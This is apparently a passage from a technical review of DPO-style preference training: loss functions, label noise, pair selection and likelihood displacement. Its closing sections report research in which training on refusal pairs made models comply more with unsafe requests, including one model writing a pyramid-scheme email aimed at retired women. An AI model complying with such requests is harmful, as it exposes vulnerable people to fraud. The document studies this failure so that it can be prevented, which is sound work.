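The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both found that once the gap is large enough, widening it does little. They disagree about whether improving the chosen answers keeps helping, probably partly because of their choice of tests. Pan and colleagues rely mainly on AlpacaEval 2. In the comparison that raised AlpacaEval 2 by 8.7 points, MMLU rose by 3.0 and GSM8K by 0.7, so an average over many tests would have shown a much smaller effect. Some of their low-quality chosen answers may also have been worse than the model's own, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* also found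 that quality matters in that range.

Pan and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to become much better than its chosen answers. Their formula supports this when beta is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, because the best policy is then exactly $\pi_w$. At the usual beta of 0.1, the policy goes far beyond $\pi_w$, as the model with 81 headings did.

Their further conclusion that rejected answers matter little doesn't hold for safety. In *More is Less*, changing only the rejected answers doubled how often the model complied with harmful requests.

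### Which pairs to keep

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) proposes filtering pairs by the quality of the chosen answer. Before each pass through the data, the model writes a new answer to every prompt, and a reward model compares it with the chosen one. If the new answer scores higher, the method permanently drops the pair. This improved a 160-million-parameter model trained on data of mixed quality. Applied to the weak pairs from the Qwen models, the filter would throw out many that proved useful. Nobody seems to have tested it on them, so a developer with such data has reason to compare results with and without it.

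Djuhera and colleagues filtered all five public datasets, keeping pairs with well-written prompts that were not very easy, where their reward model agreed with the label and gave the chosen answer a fairly high score. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in the Tülu 3 dataset, the largest and best of the five. For the Llama model, the average over 14 tests rose only from 54.0% to 54.2%. TruthfulQA rose from 56.8% to 61.5%, but IFEval and HumanEval each fell by 1 to 2 points.

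The filters changed the mix of tasks. Requests for information fell from 49% of the Tülu 3 pairs to 29% of the filtered set, and reasoning tasks fell from 19% to 6%. The team put back 17,000 maths and programming pairs, then added back 3,000 information and reasoning pairs, accepting less polished prompts for these 3,000. The average score rose to 56.0%, and the IFEval and HumanEval scores were higher than with Tülu 3. The final set of 190,000 pairs also gave the best average score for each of the seven other models they tried.

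It is less certain which addition was responsible. The paper's percentages imply that the last step raised the number of information requests from about 62,000 to 74,000, which is more than 3,000 extra pairs can account for. The benefit of checking the task mix after filtering is clearer than the effect of any particular group of pairs.

Personalised writing is a last example of how much selection matters. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a 7-billion-parameter Llama model write like particular users. They first treated the user's real text as chosen and a random sample from the base model as rejected. On three of four tasks, DPO with these pairs did worse than SFT alone. For writing abstracts, the score on ROUGE-1, which counts words shared with the user's real text, fell from 36.7 to 24.9.

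They then worked out which pairs should help most. If $q$ is the quality a developer cares about, one DPO step changes its expected value by roughly

$$\delta \approx C\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big(q(y_w) - q(y_l)\big),$$

where $z$ is the current margin in implicit reward and $C$ is a constant. The formula assumes that different answers pull the model's parameters in nearly unrelated directions. A useful pair therefore has a large difference in quality and an order that the model hasn't yet learned. Jin and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt from the SFT model and selected pairs by this rule, which raised the score for abstracts to 44.8. Selecting by the difference in quality alone did about as well.

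The pair with the widest gap among ten answers always consists of the best and the worst, so we can't tell from the result whether the size of the gap or the quality of the chosen answer matters more. The researchers measured $q$ with ROUGE, which was also their main test. Scores on METEOR, a related measure not used in the selection, rose over SFT on all four tasks, but METEOR also rewards overlap with the user's own words. Neither score measures whether readers would find the new texts closer to the user's style.

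## Choosing the loss: how DPO fits the labels too exactly

The DPO loss on a pair falls whenever the margin between the chosen and rejected answers grows, however large the margin already is. If many judges labelled the same pair, votes for the rejected answer would penalise a large margin. But most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so the loss has no such penalty.

### One label looks unanimous

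*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the KL penalty has no effect on a pair of answers when every judge prefers the same one. The Bradley–Terry model can give the preferred answer a 100% chance of winning only if its reward is infinitely higher. The best policy multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward, so it gives the losing answer a probability of zero whatever $\beta$ is.

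Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples often are. Suppose 80% of judges would prefer the first answer. The correct reward difference is $\log 4$, or 1.39. It is convenient to measure the policy's response by the log-ratio gap, which is the margin divided by beta:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

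Suppose annotators prefer one response to another 80% of the time. At a beta of 0.1, the correct gap between the two responses' log-probability ratios, measured against the reference model, is 13.9. If the pair has only one label, the data are always unanimous, so DPO widens the gap without limit, and one time in five it does so in the wrong direction. Collecting more labels makes unanimity less likely, but three labels still all agree 52% of the time, and ten do 11% of the time.

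Synthetic labels can make this overfitting worse. A reward model gives an answer the same score every time, so repeated scoring never reveals which labels are uncertain. Several different judges would at least disagree when two answers are close in quality.

The argument treats each pair separately, but a language model can't fit each pair independently, because all pairs share its parameters. Labels on similar pairs can therefore partly substitute for repeated labels on the same pair. This protection against overfitting is weak when one simple feature separates the chosen answers from the rejected ones. That was probably the case when GPT-4o's answers were always chosen over the model's own, and the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps.

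RLHF fits its reward model to the same labels with the same formula, so in theory its rewards would also become infinite. Azar and colleagues point out that in practice developers regularise the reward model, so it underfits the labels and the rewards stay finite. Beta then works as intended. If the reward model stops at a difference of 3, the best policy has a gap of 30 when beta is 0.1 and a gap of 3 when beta is 1. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit the labels and keep the rewards finite.

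### IPO's finite target

Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with a bounded one. An answer's reward is now its average chance of beating an answer drawn from $\mu$, the distribution that produced the answers in the data. This chance, written $p(y \succ \mu)$, can never exceed 1. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[p(y \succ \mu)\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

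where $\tau$ plays the part of beta. The same algebra as in the derivation of DPO shows that, for any two answers, the best policy satisfies

$$h = \frac{p(y \succ \mu) - p(y' \succ \mu)}{\tau}.$$

IPO trains the policy to satisfy this equation by minimising the squared difference between its two sides. Nobody knows the true win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that single labels can stand in for them. The substitution changes the loss only by a constant, provided both answers come independently from $\mu$. Each labelled pair then counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target for $h$ is $1/\tau$. With the loser first, the target is 0. Averaging the two squares gives

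$$\tfrac12\left[\left(h-\tfrac1\tau\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{constant}.$$

The target gap for every pair is therefore $1/(2\tau)$, and the loss rises again if the gap exceeds it. At $\tau = 0.1$ the target is 5, which makes the chosen answer 148 times as likely relative to the rejected one as it was under the reference model. At $\tau = 1$ the target is 0.5, and the chosen answer is only 1.6 times as likely. With $\tau = 0.1$ and many labels, 80% of which favour one answer, the targets of 5 and −5 average to a gap of 3. If the pair has only one label and it favours that same answer, the gap is 5, which is an error of 2, whereas DPO's error would be infinite.

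The evidence in the 2024 paper comes from toy problems without a language model. One problem had three answers and one label for each pair, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave answer A every time at every value of $\tau$ tested. IPO stayed close to the uniform reference model when $\tau$ was large.

Two of the other toy results are less convincing. Azar and colleagues use one to show that DPO eliminates an answer that has never won, but the dataset printed in the paper omits that answer, so neither loss would change its score. In the other, one of four answers beats each of the rest 75% of the time. IPO ranked it first, while DPO ranked an answer that wins about half its comparisons above it. But when all pairs are equally common, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their share of wins, so with enough labels DPO should also have ranked the 75% answer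 first. DPO's ranking probably came from the sampling or the training run.

### Allowing for wrong labels

IPO limits how far any label can push the policy. Wrong labels cause a further problem, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (Houliston, Pace and colleagues, 2024) traces to the weight in DPO's gradient. Once a model has learned from other pairs which kind of answer is better, a pair with reversed labels has a negative margin, and DPO gives such pairs the most weight.

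The simplest remedy is label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed in 2023 under the name conservative DPO. It treats each label as having a chance $\epsilon$ of being wrong. With $m = \beta h$ for the margin, the loss is

$$-(1-\epsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \epsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

For a single label, this loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\epsilon$, so the gap has a finite target of $\log\big((1-\epsilon)/\epsilon\big)/\beta$. That target can still be very large. If $\epsilon$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, it is about 22, and reaching it raises the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's to about 3.5 billion times its starting value.

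Robust DPO starts from a different idea. If a known share of labels is flipped, their average effect can be subtracted from the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the formula as

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(m) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(-m)}{1-2\epsilon}, \qquad \mathcal{L}(m) = -\log\sigma(m).$$

Robust DPO removes the bias that random flips introduce across many labels, but it makes the certainty problem worse for a single label. Its loss simplifies to $\mathcal{L}(m) - \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}m$, which falls towards minus infinity as the margin $m$ grows. DPO's weight on a pair shrinks towards zero as the model learns the pair, but robust DPO's weight never drops below 0.125 when $\epsilon$ is 0.1.

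Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a third loss, unbiased DPO:

$$-\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative log-probability of the observed label when a share $\epsilon$ of labels is flipped. Its main advantage is that it gives almost no weight to pairs that the model confidently ranks against the label. At a margin of −5 with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the weight is 0.05 under unbiased DPO and 0.99 under DPO. Unbiased DPO gives the most weight to pairs near the boundary, where the model is least sure.

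The table shows the gap at which each loss reaches its minimum for one pair, with beta, $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ all at 0.1. Setting beta and $\tau$ to the same number doesn't make them equally strong, so the useful comparison is along each row.

| Loss | One label | Unlimited labels, 80% for one answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | no limit | 13.9 |
| IPO | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Label smoothing | 22.0 | 10.5 |
| Robust DPO | no limit | 19.5 |
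| Unbiased DPO | no limit | 19.5 |

Robust and unbiased DPO end up with a larger gap than DPO because they treat some of the 20% of dissenting labels as mistakes. The data look the same whether opinion is really split 80–20 or everyone agrees and 20% of the labels were flipped. If the developer had set $\epsilon$ to 0.2, both losses would treat all the dissent as error, and the gap would again have no limit.

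Wang, Liu and colleagues prove that their loss still has the correct optimum when the developer overestimates the flip rate, and they advise setting $\epsilon$ high. But their proof assumes that the true preference is always certain. Where people really disagree, a high $\epsilon$ makes the policy overconfident. The textbook suggests a flip rate of 5% to 20% for most annotation, while Wang, Liu and colleagues cite a usual range of 20% to 40%.

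### Fitting the size of the difference

Scoring two answers gives more information than labelling one as preferred. A reward model might rate one pair at 4.0 and 3.9 and another at 4.0 and 1.0, but DPO treats the two pairs alike. NVIDIA's team thought this was one reason Nemotron-4 overfitted, because some rejected answers were only slightly worse than the chosen ones and DPO was unnecessarily "unlearning" them.

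Their reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO) trains the policy's margin to match the difference in reward. Let $g$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. The loss is

$$\sigma(g)\log\frac{\sigma(g)}{\sigma(m)} + \big(1-\sigma(g)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(g)}{1-\sigma(m)}.$$

It is zero when $m = g$ and positive otherwise. This is equivalent to label smoothing with $\epsilon = 1-\sigma(g)$ set separately for each pair. A difference of 0.2 in reward corresponds to an $\epsilon$ of 0.45, and a difference of 2 to an $\epsilon$ of 0.12. A near-tie therefore changes the policy only slightly, while a clear win still has a strong effect. Any error in the reward model's scores also becomes part of the target.

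NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO, each starting from the previous round's model and using it as the reference. Most of the gain came in the first round, which raised IFEval by 16.5 points, GSM8K by 2.6 and the MT-Bench grade by 0.31, while MMLU barely changed. These figures don't show how much the loss contributed, because the team also increased the number of pairs from 160,000 to 300,000, filtered the chosen answers less strictly, and replaced the reference model with the one DPO had produced. The right comparison would have been a second run of DPO with the same changes.

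Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, combine ratings with labels in two ways. Their Rating DPO adds the rating to the reward, which gives the loss

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta h - \frac{\beta}{\beta_1}g\right),$$

where $g$ is now the difference in rating and a smaller $\beta_1$ means more trust in the ratings. The policy has to exceed a gap of $g/\beta_1$ before the loss on a pair drops below its usual starting value. Beyond that point the loss keeps falling, so a single label still has no finite target. A second version adds a penalty of $(g-\beta h)^2/(2V)$ to the ordinary DPO loss, where $V$ is the assumed variance of the errors in the ratings. This one does have a finite target, at most $V$ above the rating difference.

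The team trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and compared their answers with GPT-4's on two chat benchmarks, using a Claude model as the judge. Rating DPO had the highest win rate in three of the six tests and came second or third in the others. RPO was best in one. Viano and colleagues describe RPO as hard to tune, but their formula for it reverses the order of the two distributions in NVIDIA's. The reversed version has a very weak gradient when the policy is confidently wrong, so if they used it, their results are weak evidence about NVIDIA's version.

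The second version also beat Distilled DPO, an older method that fits only the ratings. Since $V$ was 0.01, the two methods had almost the same target. The learning rate for Distilled DPO was ten times lower, which could explain some of the difference.

Ratings can be wrong too. When the researchers swapped the two ratings in up to 30% of pairs, Rating DPO got worse quickly with $\beta_1$ at 1/40 but hardly changed with $\beta_1$ at 1/10. A developer who hasn't tested a judge can therefore still use its scores, with the larger $\beta_1$ as the cautious choice. The second version still did better than DPO when only half the pairs had ratings.

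### Experiments with flipped labels

To find out how much wrong labels matter, researchers deliberately flip some of a dataset's labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with 19,852 general chat pairs and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They gave label smoothing and robust DPO the true flip rate, an advantage no developer would have in practice.

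They also tested two methods designed to assess each label separately. Their own gives every pair a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 keeps the label as given, 0.5 removes its influence and 0 reverses it, and the weight falls when the model strongly favours the response labelled as worse. The other method, from *PLC-DPO* (2026), uses the margin to estimate whether a label is right, flipped or a tie, and mixes the corresponding losses.

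The table shows how often a reward model rated each policy's answers higher than those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. A score of 50 means equal quality. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Loss | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
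| Reliability weights | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Label smoothing did worse than plain DPO at every flip rate, probably because it adjusts for label errors that DPO's fit already reflects. If judges always prefer one answer but 30% of labels are flipped, that answer wins 70% of the labels, and DPO's best fit is already 70%. Smoothing by another 30% lowers it to 58%, so the model learns every preference more weakly, including the correct ones.

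The two methods that assess each label held steady, and both beat plain DPO even with no added flips. Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs only as often as if it had chosen pairs at random. Their own method did better, with 26% to 51% of its correction on flipped pairs, but it detected fewer than a third of the flips and wrongly reduced the weight of 11% to 13% of the correct labels. Much of the benefit probably comes from limiting the influence of pairs that are hard for the model to fit, whether or not their labels are wrong.

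Any method for finding flipped labels also has a limit, because close calls can produce labels that look wrong but are not. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, even someone who knows the true reward difference $d$ will misjudge whether it was flipped with a probability of at least $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 20% for an 80–20 preference.

Studies that measure accuracy rank the losses differently. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), where the chance of a label being flipped depended on the pair, label smoothing and robust DPO were both more resilient than plain DPO. Accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on which answer has the higher implicit reward, so a smaller margin doesn't lower it, but it can make the model's own answers less distinct from those of the starting model. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) found IPO 3.78%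 more accurate than DPO on average. The paper's own method, Dr. DPO, which guards against the worst case among datasets similar to its training data, ranked 66.2% of pairs correctly with the original labels and 58.8% with 40% of the labels flipped.

Errors that follow a pattern are harder to correct than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tested labels flipped according to length to create a preference for shorter answers. Dr. DPO performed worse than plain DPO at flip rates of 20% and above. A loss designed for random flips cannot distinguish a judge's consistent bias from a real preference.

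Flipped labels also affect calibration. In *TUR-DPO* (2026), flipping 30% of the labels lowered DPO's win rate on school maths problems from 58.7% to 42.1% and raised the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.10 to 0.16.

### Answers outside the pair

A finite target keeps the two answers in a pair from moving too far apart, but both can still move far from their original probabilities, so likelihood displacement can still occur. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (Jiang, Huang and Wei, 2024) makes this objection to both DPO and IPO.

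The IPO paper's proof that IPO has a single best policy requires the pairs to include every answer the reference model might give, a condition stated in an appendix. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C equally often, but the data contains only a single label preferring A to B. At $\tau = 0.1$, as long as the policy makes A 148 times as likely as B, IPO's loss is the same whether the policy gives C a third of the time or 99% of the time. A language model's preference data likewise omits almost every answer the model could give.

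Jiang and colleagues tested how preference training affects other abilities. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on either commonsense questions or maths problems, then ran preference training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has little to do with either.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, commonsense run (%) | 84.1 | 80.1 | 81.7 |
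| GSM8K, maths run (%) | 64.8 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| MATH, maths run (%) | 17.0 | 12.9 | 12.2 |
| TruthfulQA, maths run (%) | 31.2 | 35.1 | 32.7 |

IPO lost as much in maths as DPO did and gained less in truthfulness. On this evidence, switching to a squared loss does not protect abilities that the preference pairs don't cover. Continuing to train on the SFT data did protect them. Jiang and colleagues' proposed method includes this training and scored 67.1% on GSM8K and 16.0% on MATH.

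The team ran each loss only once and used the same learning rate for all of them, so better-tuned versions might compare differently. Part of the drop in score was also specific to the preceding SFT stage. When the SFT data did not include HellaSwag questions, DPO raised the HellaSwag score from 77.3% to 82.0%. In the commonsense run, DPO may therefore have partly undone a specialised gain from SFT.

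### Early stopping as a substitute

In practice, DPO models don't give rejected answers a probability of zero, because developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) points out that with one label per pair, DPO's optimum doesn't depend on the reference model. According to the paper, trained models still resemble their reference models because of early stopping and other limits on training.

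Stopping works fairly well because DPO overshoots more and more slowly, though without limit. Suppose the margin $m$ on one pair grows at a rate proportional to DPO's weight, $\sigma(-m)$. The time needed to reach a margin $m$ is then proportional to $e^m + m - 1$. If 100 steps bring the margin to 1.39, the correct value for an 80–20 preference, it takes about 400 steps in total to reach twice that margin and 1,500 to reach three times.

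Early stopping ends training on every pair at once, which is a weakness because pairs with an obvious difference may already have margins far above the correct value when the harder ones have barely moved. IPO instead gives all pairs the same target, while RPO sets a separate target for each pair. It is uncertain whether using targets improves on a well-timed stop. Azar and colleagues deliberately trained their toy policies to convergence, and Jiang and colleagues trained every model for a single pass, so neither group compared IPO with DPO at its best stopping point. IPO can also over-optimise, so it still needs a well-chosen stopping point.

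### When the reference model is already right

Hu and colleagues raise a broader objection to both DPO and IPO. Suppose the reference model is ideal on some prompts and poor on others. Both losses depend on the policy only through how it differs from the reference model, and for almost any set of labels, some change from that model will reduce them. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the data, a policy that minimises such a loss and improves where the reference model is poor must get worse where the reference model is ideal.

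How serious this overfitting is depends on which policy counts as ideal. One proposed ideal is a policy that gives answers in the same proportions as people prefer them. If 80% of judges prefer answer A to answer B, the policy should give A four times as often. Suppose the reference model already does so. With unlimited labels, DPO at a beta of 0.1 would raise the ratio to about 4 million to 1, and IPO at $\tau = 0.1$ would raise it to about 80 to 1. A developer who wants varied answers would consider these increases harmful, but one who wants the most popular answer every time would welcome them. If the 20% came from careless judges, a policy that kept the original 4 to 1 ratio would reproduce their mistakes.

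One of the losses that Hu and colleagues propose sets the target directly as a mixture of the label and the reference model:

$$\Big(p_\theta - \big[\lambda\,p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)\big]\Big)^2, \qquad p_\theta = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)+\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the same fraction for the reference model, and $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. In the example, the labels for A and for B average out to a target of exactly 80%, whatever $\lambda$ is, so the policy does not change. This loss still constrains only the ratio within each pair. A second version adds a KL penalty on answers sampled from the reference model, which also constrains answers outside the pairs. In toy tests, both versions reached the intended proportions, while DPO and IPO collapsed to a single answer. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, both also had higher win rates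 than DPO and IPO on dialogue and film reviews, as judged by GPT-4.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected answer

The opposite case arises when the reference model favours the answer that the judge rejected. Yuan, Yu and colleagues argue in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, a 2026 conference paper, that DPO eases off too early on these pairs, because the margin can be positive before the policy prefers the chosen answer. They call this premature satisfaction.

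DPO's margin is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, where $\Delta$ is the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Their fix, Hybrid-DPO, replaces $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with zero whenever it is negative. Suppose the reference model makes the rejected answer 100 times as likely as the chosen one, and training has reduced that ratio to two. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, DPO's weight on the pair has dropped to 0.40, while Hybrid-DPO's is still 0.52. Yuan, Yu and colleagues report higher win rates than with DPO.

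With one label per pair, DPO would eventually reverse the reference model's ranking anyway, because its margin has no limit. Hybrid-DPO's change matters because real training stops early. The change also works against the losses designed for wrong labels. When a capable reference model ranks a pair differently from the label, the label is often wrong. Hybrid-DPO pushes harder on those pairs, while unbiased DPO and reliability weights reduce their influence once the model has confidently learned the opposite of the label. A developer choosing between them needs to know whether the judge or the reference model is more often right when their rankings differ. Checking a few dozen such pairs by hand could help to settle this.

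## Checking where the probability goes

In their 2024 paper on over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues use a small example to show how little the DPO loss constrains answers outside the pairs. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contains two labels, one preferring answer 1 to answer 2 and the other preferring 2 to 1. If the reference model makes answers 1 and 2 equally likely, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy does the same. A policy with probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) reaches that minimum, but so does (0, 0, 1), at least in the limit, even though it always gives answer 3, which no judge has seen.

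The contradictory labels are there only to give the loss a finite minimum. With a single label, the share of probability that goes to answer 3 would not affect the loss either, as in the earlier three-answer example for IPO.

The example shows what the loss permits, but training might still avoid such solutions. Rafailov and colleagues checked this with a small network that picked one of three actions at each step. They trained it to imitate one sequence of actions, then trained it on a single preference pair in which that sequence was the chosen one. With DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, training moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, and both sequences in the pair became less likely.

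### How one pair can raise an opposite answer

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named likelihood displacement and looked for its cause in the simplest case they could build. Each prompt contained a statement and asked the model whether it would say such a thing, which it had to answer in one token. After SFT, they ran DPO for 100 steps on one prompt with one preference pair, such as "No" over "Never". They repeated this up to ten times with different prompts. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability at any point in training, averaged over the runs.

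| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall of the chosen token | Tokens with a different meaning that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | none |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of the same answer, such as "yes" without a capital. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

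Because the falls are measured from a peak during training, some look more lasting than they were. Gemma's "No" was still about 84 percentage points more likely after 100 steps than before DPO. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 40 points by step 5, but by step 25 it was no longer among the tokens that had risen most, and a lower-case "no" had gained 90. A developer who looked only at the finished model would have missed the reversal. The experiment does rule out some explanations from earlier papers. Displacement does not require a large dataset or long answers, and it also occurred in models that had skipped SFT and in models trained with IPO.

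The cause is how a language model picks its next token. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding $h$. Every token $z$ in the vocabulary has its own list, the unembedding $W_z$, and the product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$ is that token's logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and scales the results into probabilities that add up to 1.

For a one-token pair, DPO pushes $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$, which widens the gap between the two logits. Every other token's logit then changes in proportion to

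$$\langle W_z,\ W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle.$$

If the two tokens mean nearly the same thing, subtracting one token's vector from the other's removes most of what they share, including the meaning that made the chosen token a good answer. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never" had a component of length 0.16 along the vector for "No" and one of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

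Suppose each token is represented by two numbers, the first running from no (negative) to yes (positive) and the second measuring emphasis. "No" is (−1, 0), "Yes" is (1, 0) and "Never" is (−1.5, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (0.5, −1), so a step in that direction lowers the logit of "No" by 0.5, lowers that of "Never" by 1.75 and raises that of "Yes" by 0.5. If the model started at 80% "No", 15% "Yes" and 5% "Never", it ends at 65%, 33% and 1%. The ratio of "No" to "Never" has risen from 16 to 56, which lowers the loss, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled.

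Training also adjusts the unembeddings, which directly raises the chosen token's logit. Whether the probability of "No" falls in a real model depends on which effect is stronger.

### Prompts that no pair mentions

All prompts share the same unembeddings, so training on one prompt can move the answers to another. Razin and colleagues work this out for one-token answers. A pair with prompt $\tilde x$ changes the log-probability of token $z$ after a different prompt $x$ in proportion to

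$$\langle h_x, h_{\tilde x}\rangle\Big(\mathbb{1}[z=\tilde y_w]-\mathbb{1}[z=\tilde y_l]+\pi(\tilde y_l \mid x)-\pi(\tilde y_w \mid x)\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. They derive it for prompts that have a pair of their own, but the same algebra applies to a prompt with none. Suppose $z$ is the correct answer to a factual question, and the model's embedding of that question resembles its embedding of some training prompt. The correct answer loses probability if it was the rejected answer to the training prompt. It can also lose if it appears nowhere in the pair, provided that the chosen token is a likelier wrong answer to the question than the rejected token is.

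The formula treats hidden embeddings as free parameters. In a real network, shared layers produce these embeddings, so one prompt can affect another in additional ways.

The amount of damage depends on the task. An open-ended request has many good answers, so probability lost from one will often move to another. A maths problem or a question of fact has only a few, so almost any probability that leaves the right answer goes to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest this may explain why DPO lowered maths and reasoning scores in earlier papers.

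### Scoring pairs for similarity

For answers of ordinary length, the hidden embeddings of the two answers also matter. The model produces one embedding before each token, and Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen answer tends to fall further when the embeddings along the two answers point in similar directions. They turn this into a score for each pair, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

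$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \|S_w\|^2, \qquad S_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$$

Here $h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$ is the embedding after the prompt and the first $k-1$ tokens of the chosen answer, and $S_l$ is the corresponding sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts a larger fall. The exact theorem gives each product of embeddings its own coefficient, which changes during training. These coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets tested, so the score sets them all to 1. Scoring a dataset takes one pass through the model and no training.

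To test the score, they ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of the chosen answers, for all three models. In the lowest-scoring group, the chosen answers became more likely. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the two answers and the similarity of their final embeddings, barely predicted the size of the fall.

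Length may explain part of this success. In current models nearly all the products between embeddings are positive, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms to the score and a long chosen answer lowers it. In pairs with high scores, the rejected answer did tend to be the longer one. Neither of the two rival measures captures a difference in length, so it is unclear how much better CHES predicts displacement than a token count would. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a version of CHES that replaces the sums with averages, which removes most of the dependence on length.

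### Training a model to refuse and getting compliance

The most alarming result in *Unintentional Unalignment* comes from preference pairs meant only to teach refusal. The researchers took about 370 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for testing refusals, and had each model write two answers to every request. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose between the answers when both had the same label.

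After one pass of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 33.4% of these requests, down from 74.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT refused 54.8%, down from 80.5%. With this many requests, the standard error is below 3 points, and refusal rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Before training, Llama twice refused, in almost the same words, to write an email drawing retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

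In more than 70% of the pairs, the chosen and rejected responses were both refusals, like "No" and "Never" but full-length. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered that of the chosen one, and the probability shifted to compliant responses. Razin and colleagues then trained separately on pairs of two refusals and pairs of two harmful answers, and refusal rates fell in both cases.

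"Unintentional Unalignment" compares three remedies: adding a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, and replacing the data with pairs in which a refusal from another model is preferred to a non-refusal, with both labelled as such by humans.

| Training | Chosen log-probability, Gemma | Chosen log-probability, Llama | Refusals |
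|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on the least similar 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | rose more than with the SFT term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |

In the filtered run, the chosen answers became far less likely, yet the model refused more often, presumably because the lost probability went to refusals worded differently. The log-probability of the chosen answers is therefore a poor substitute for counting refusals.

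The filter kept only about 18 pairs. If the filtered run also made a single pass in batches of 32, it had one update, compared with about a dozen in the full run. Fewer updates could explain why refusals did not fall, but would not easily explain why they rose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, but refusals dropped again when more were kept. The researchers also used the highest learning rate at which training stayed stable, so a lower rate might do less harm.

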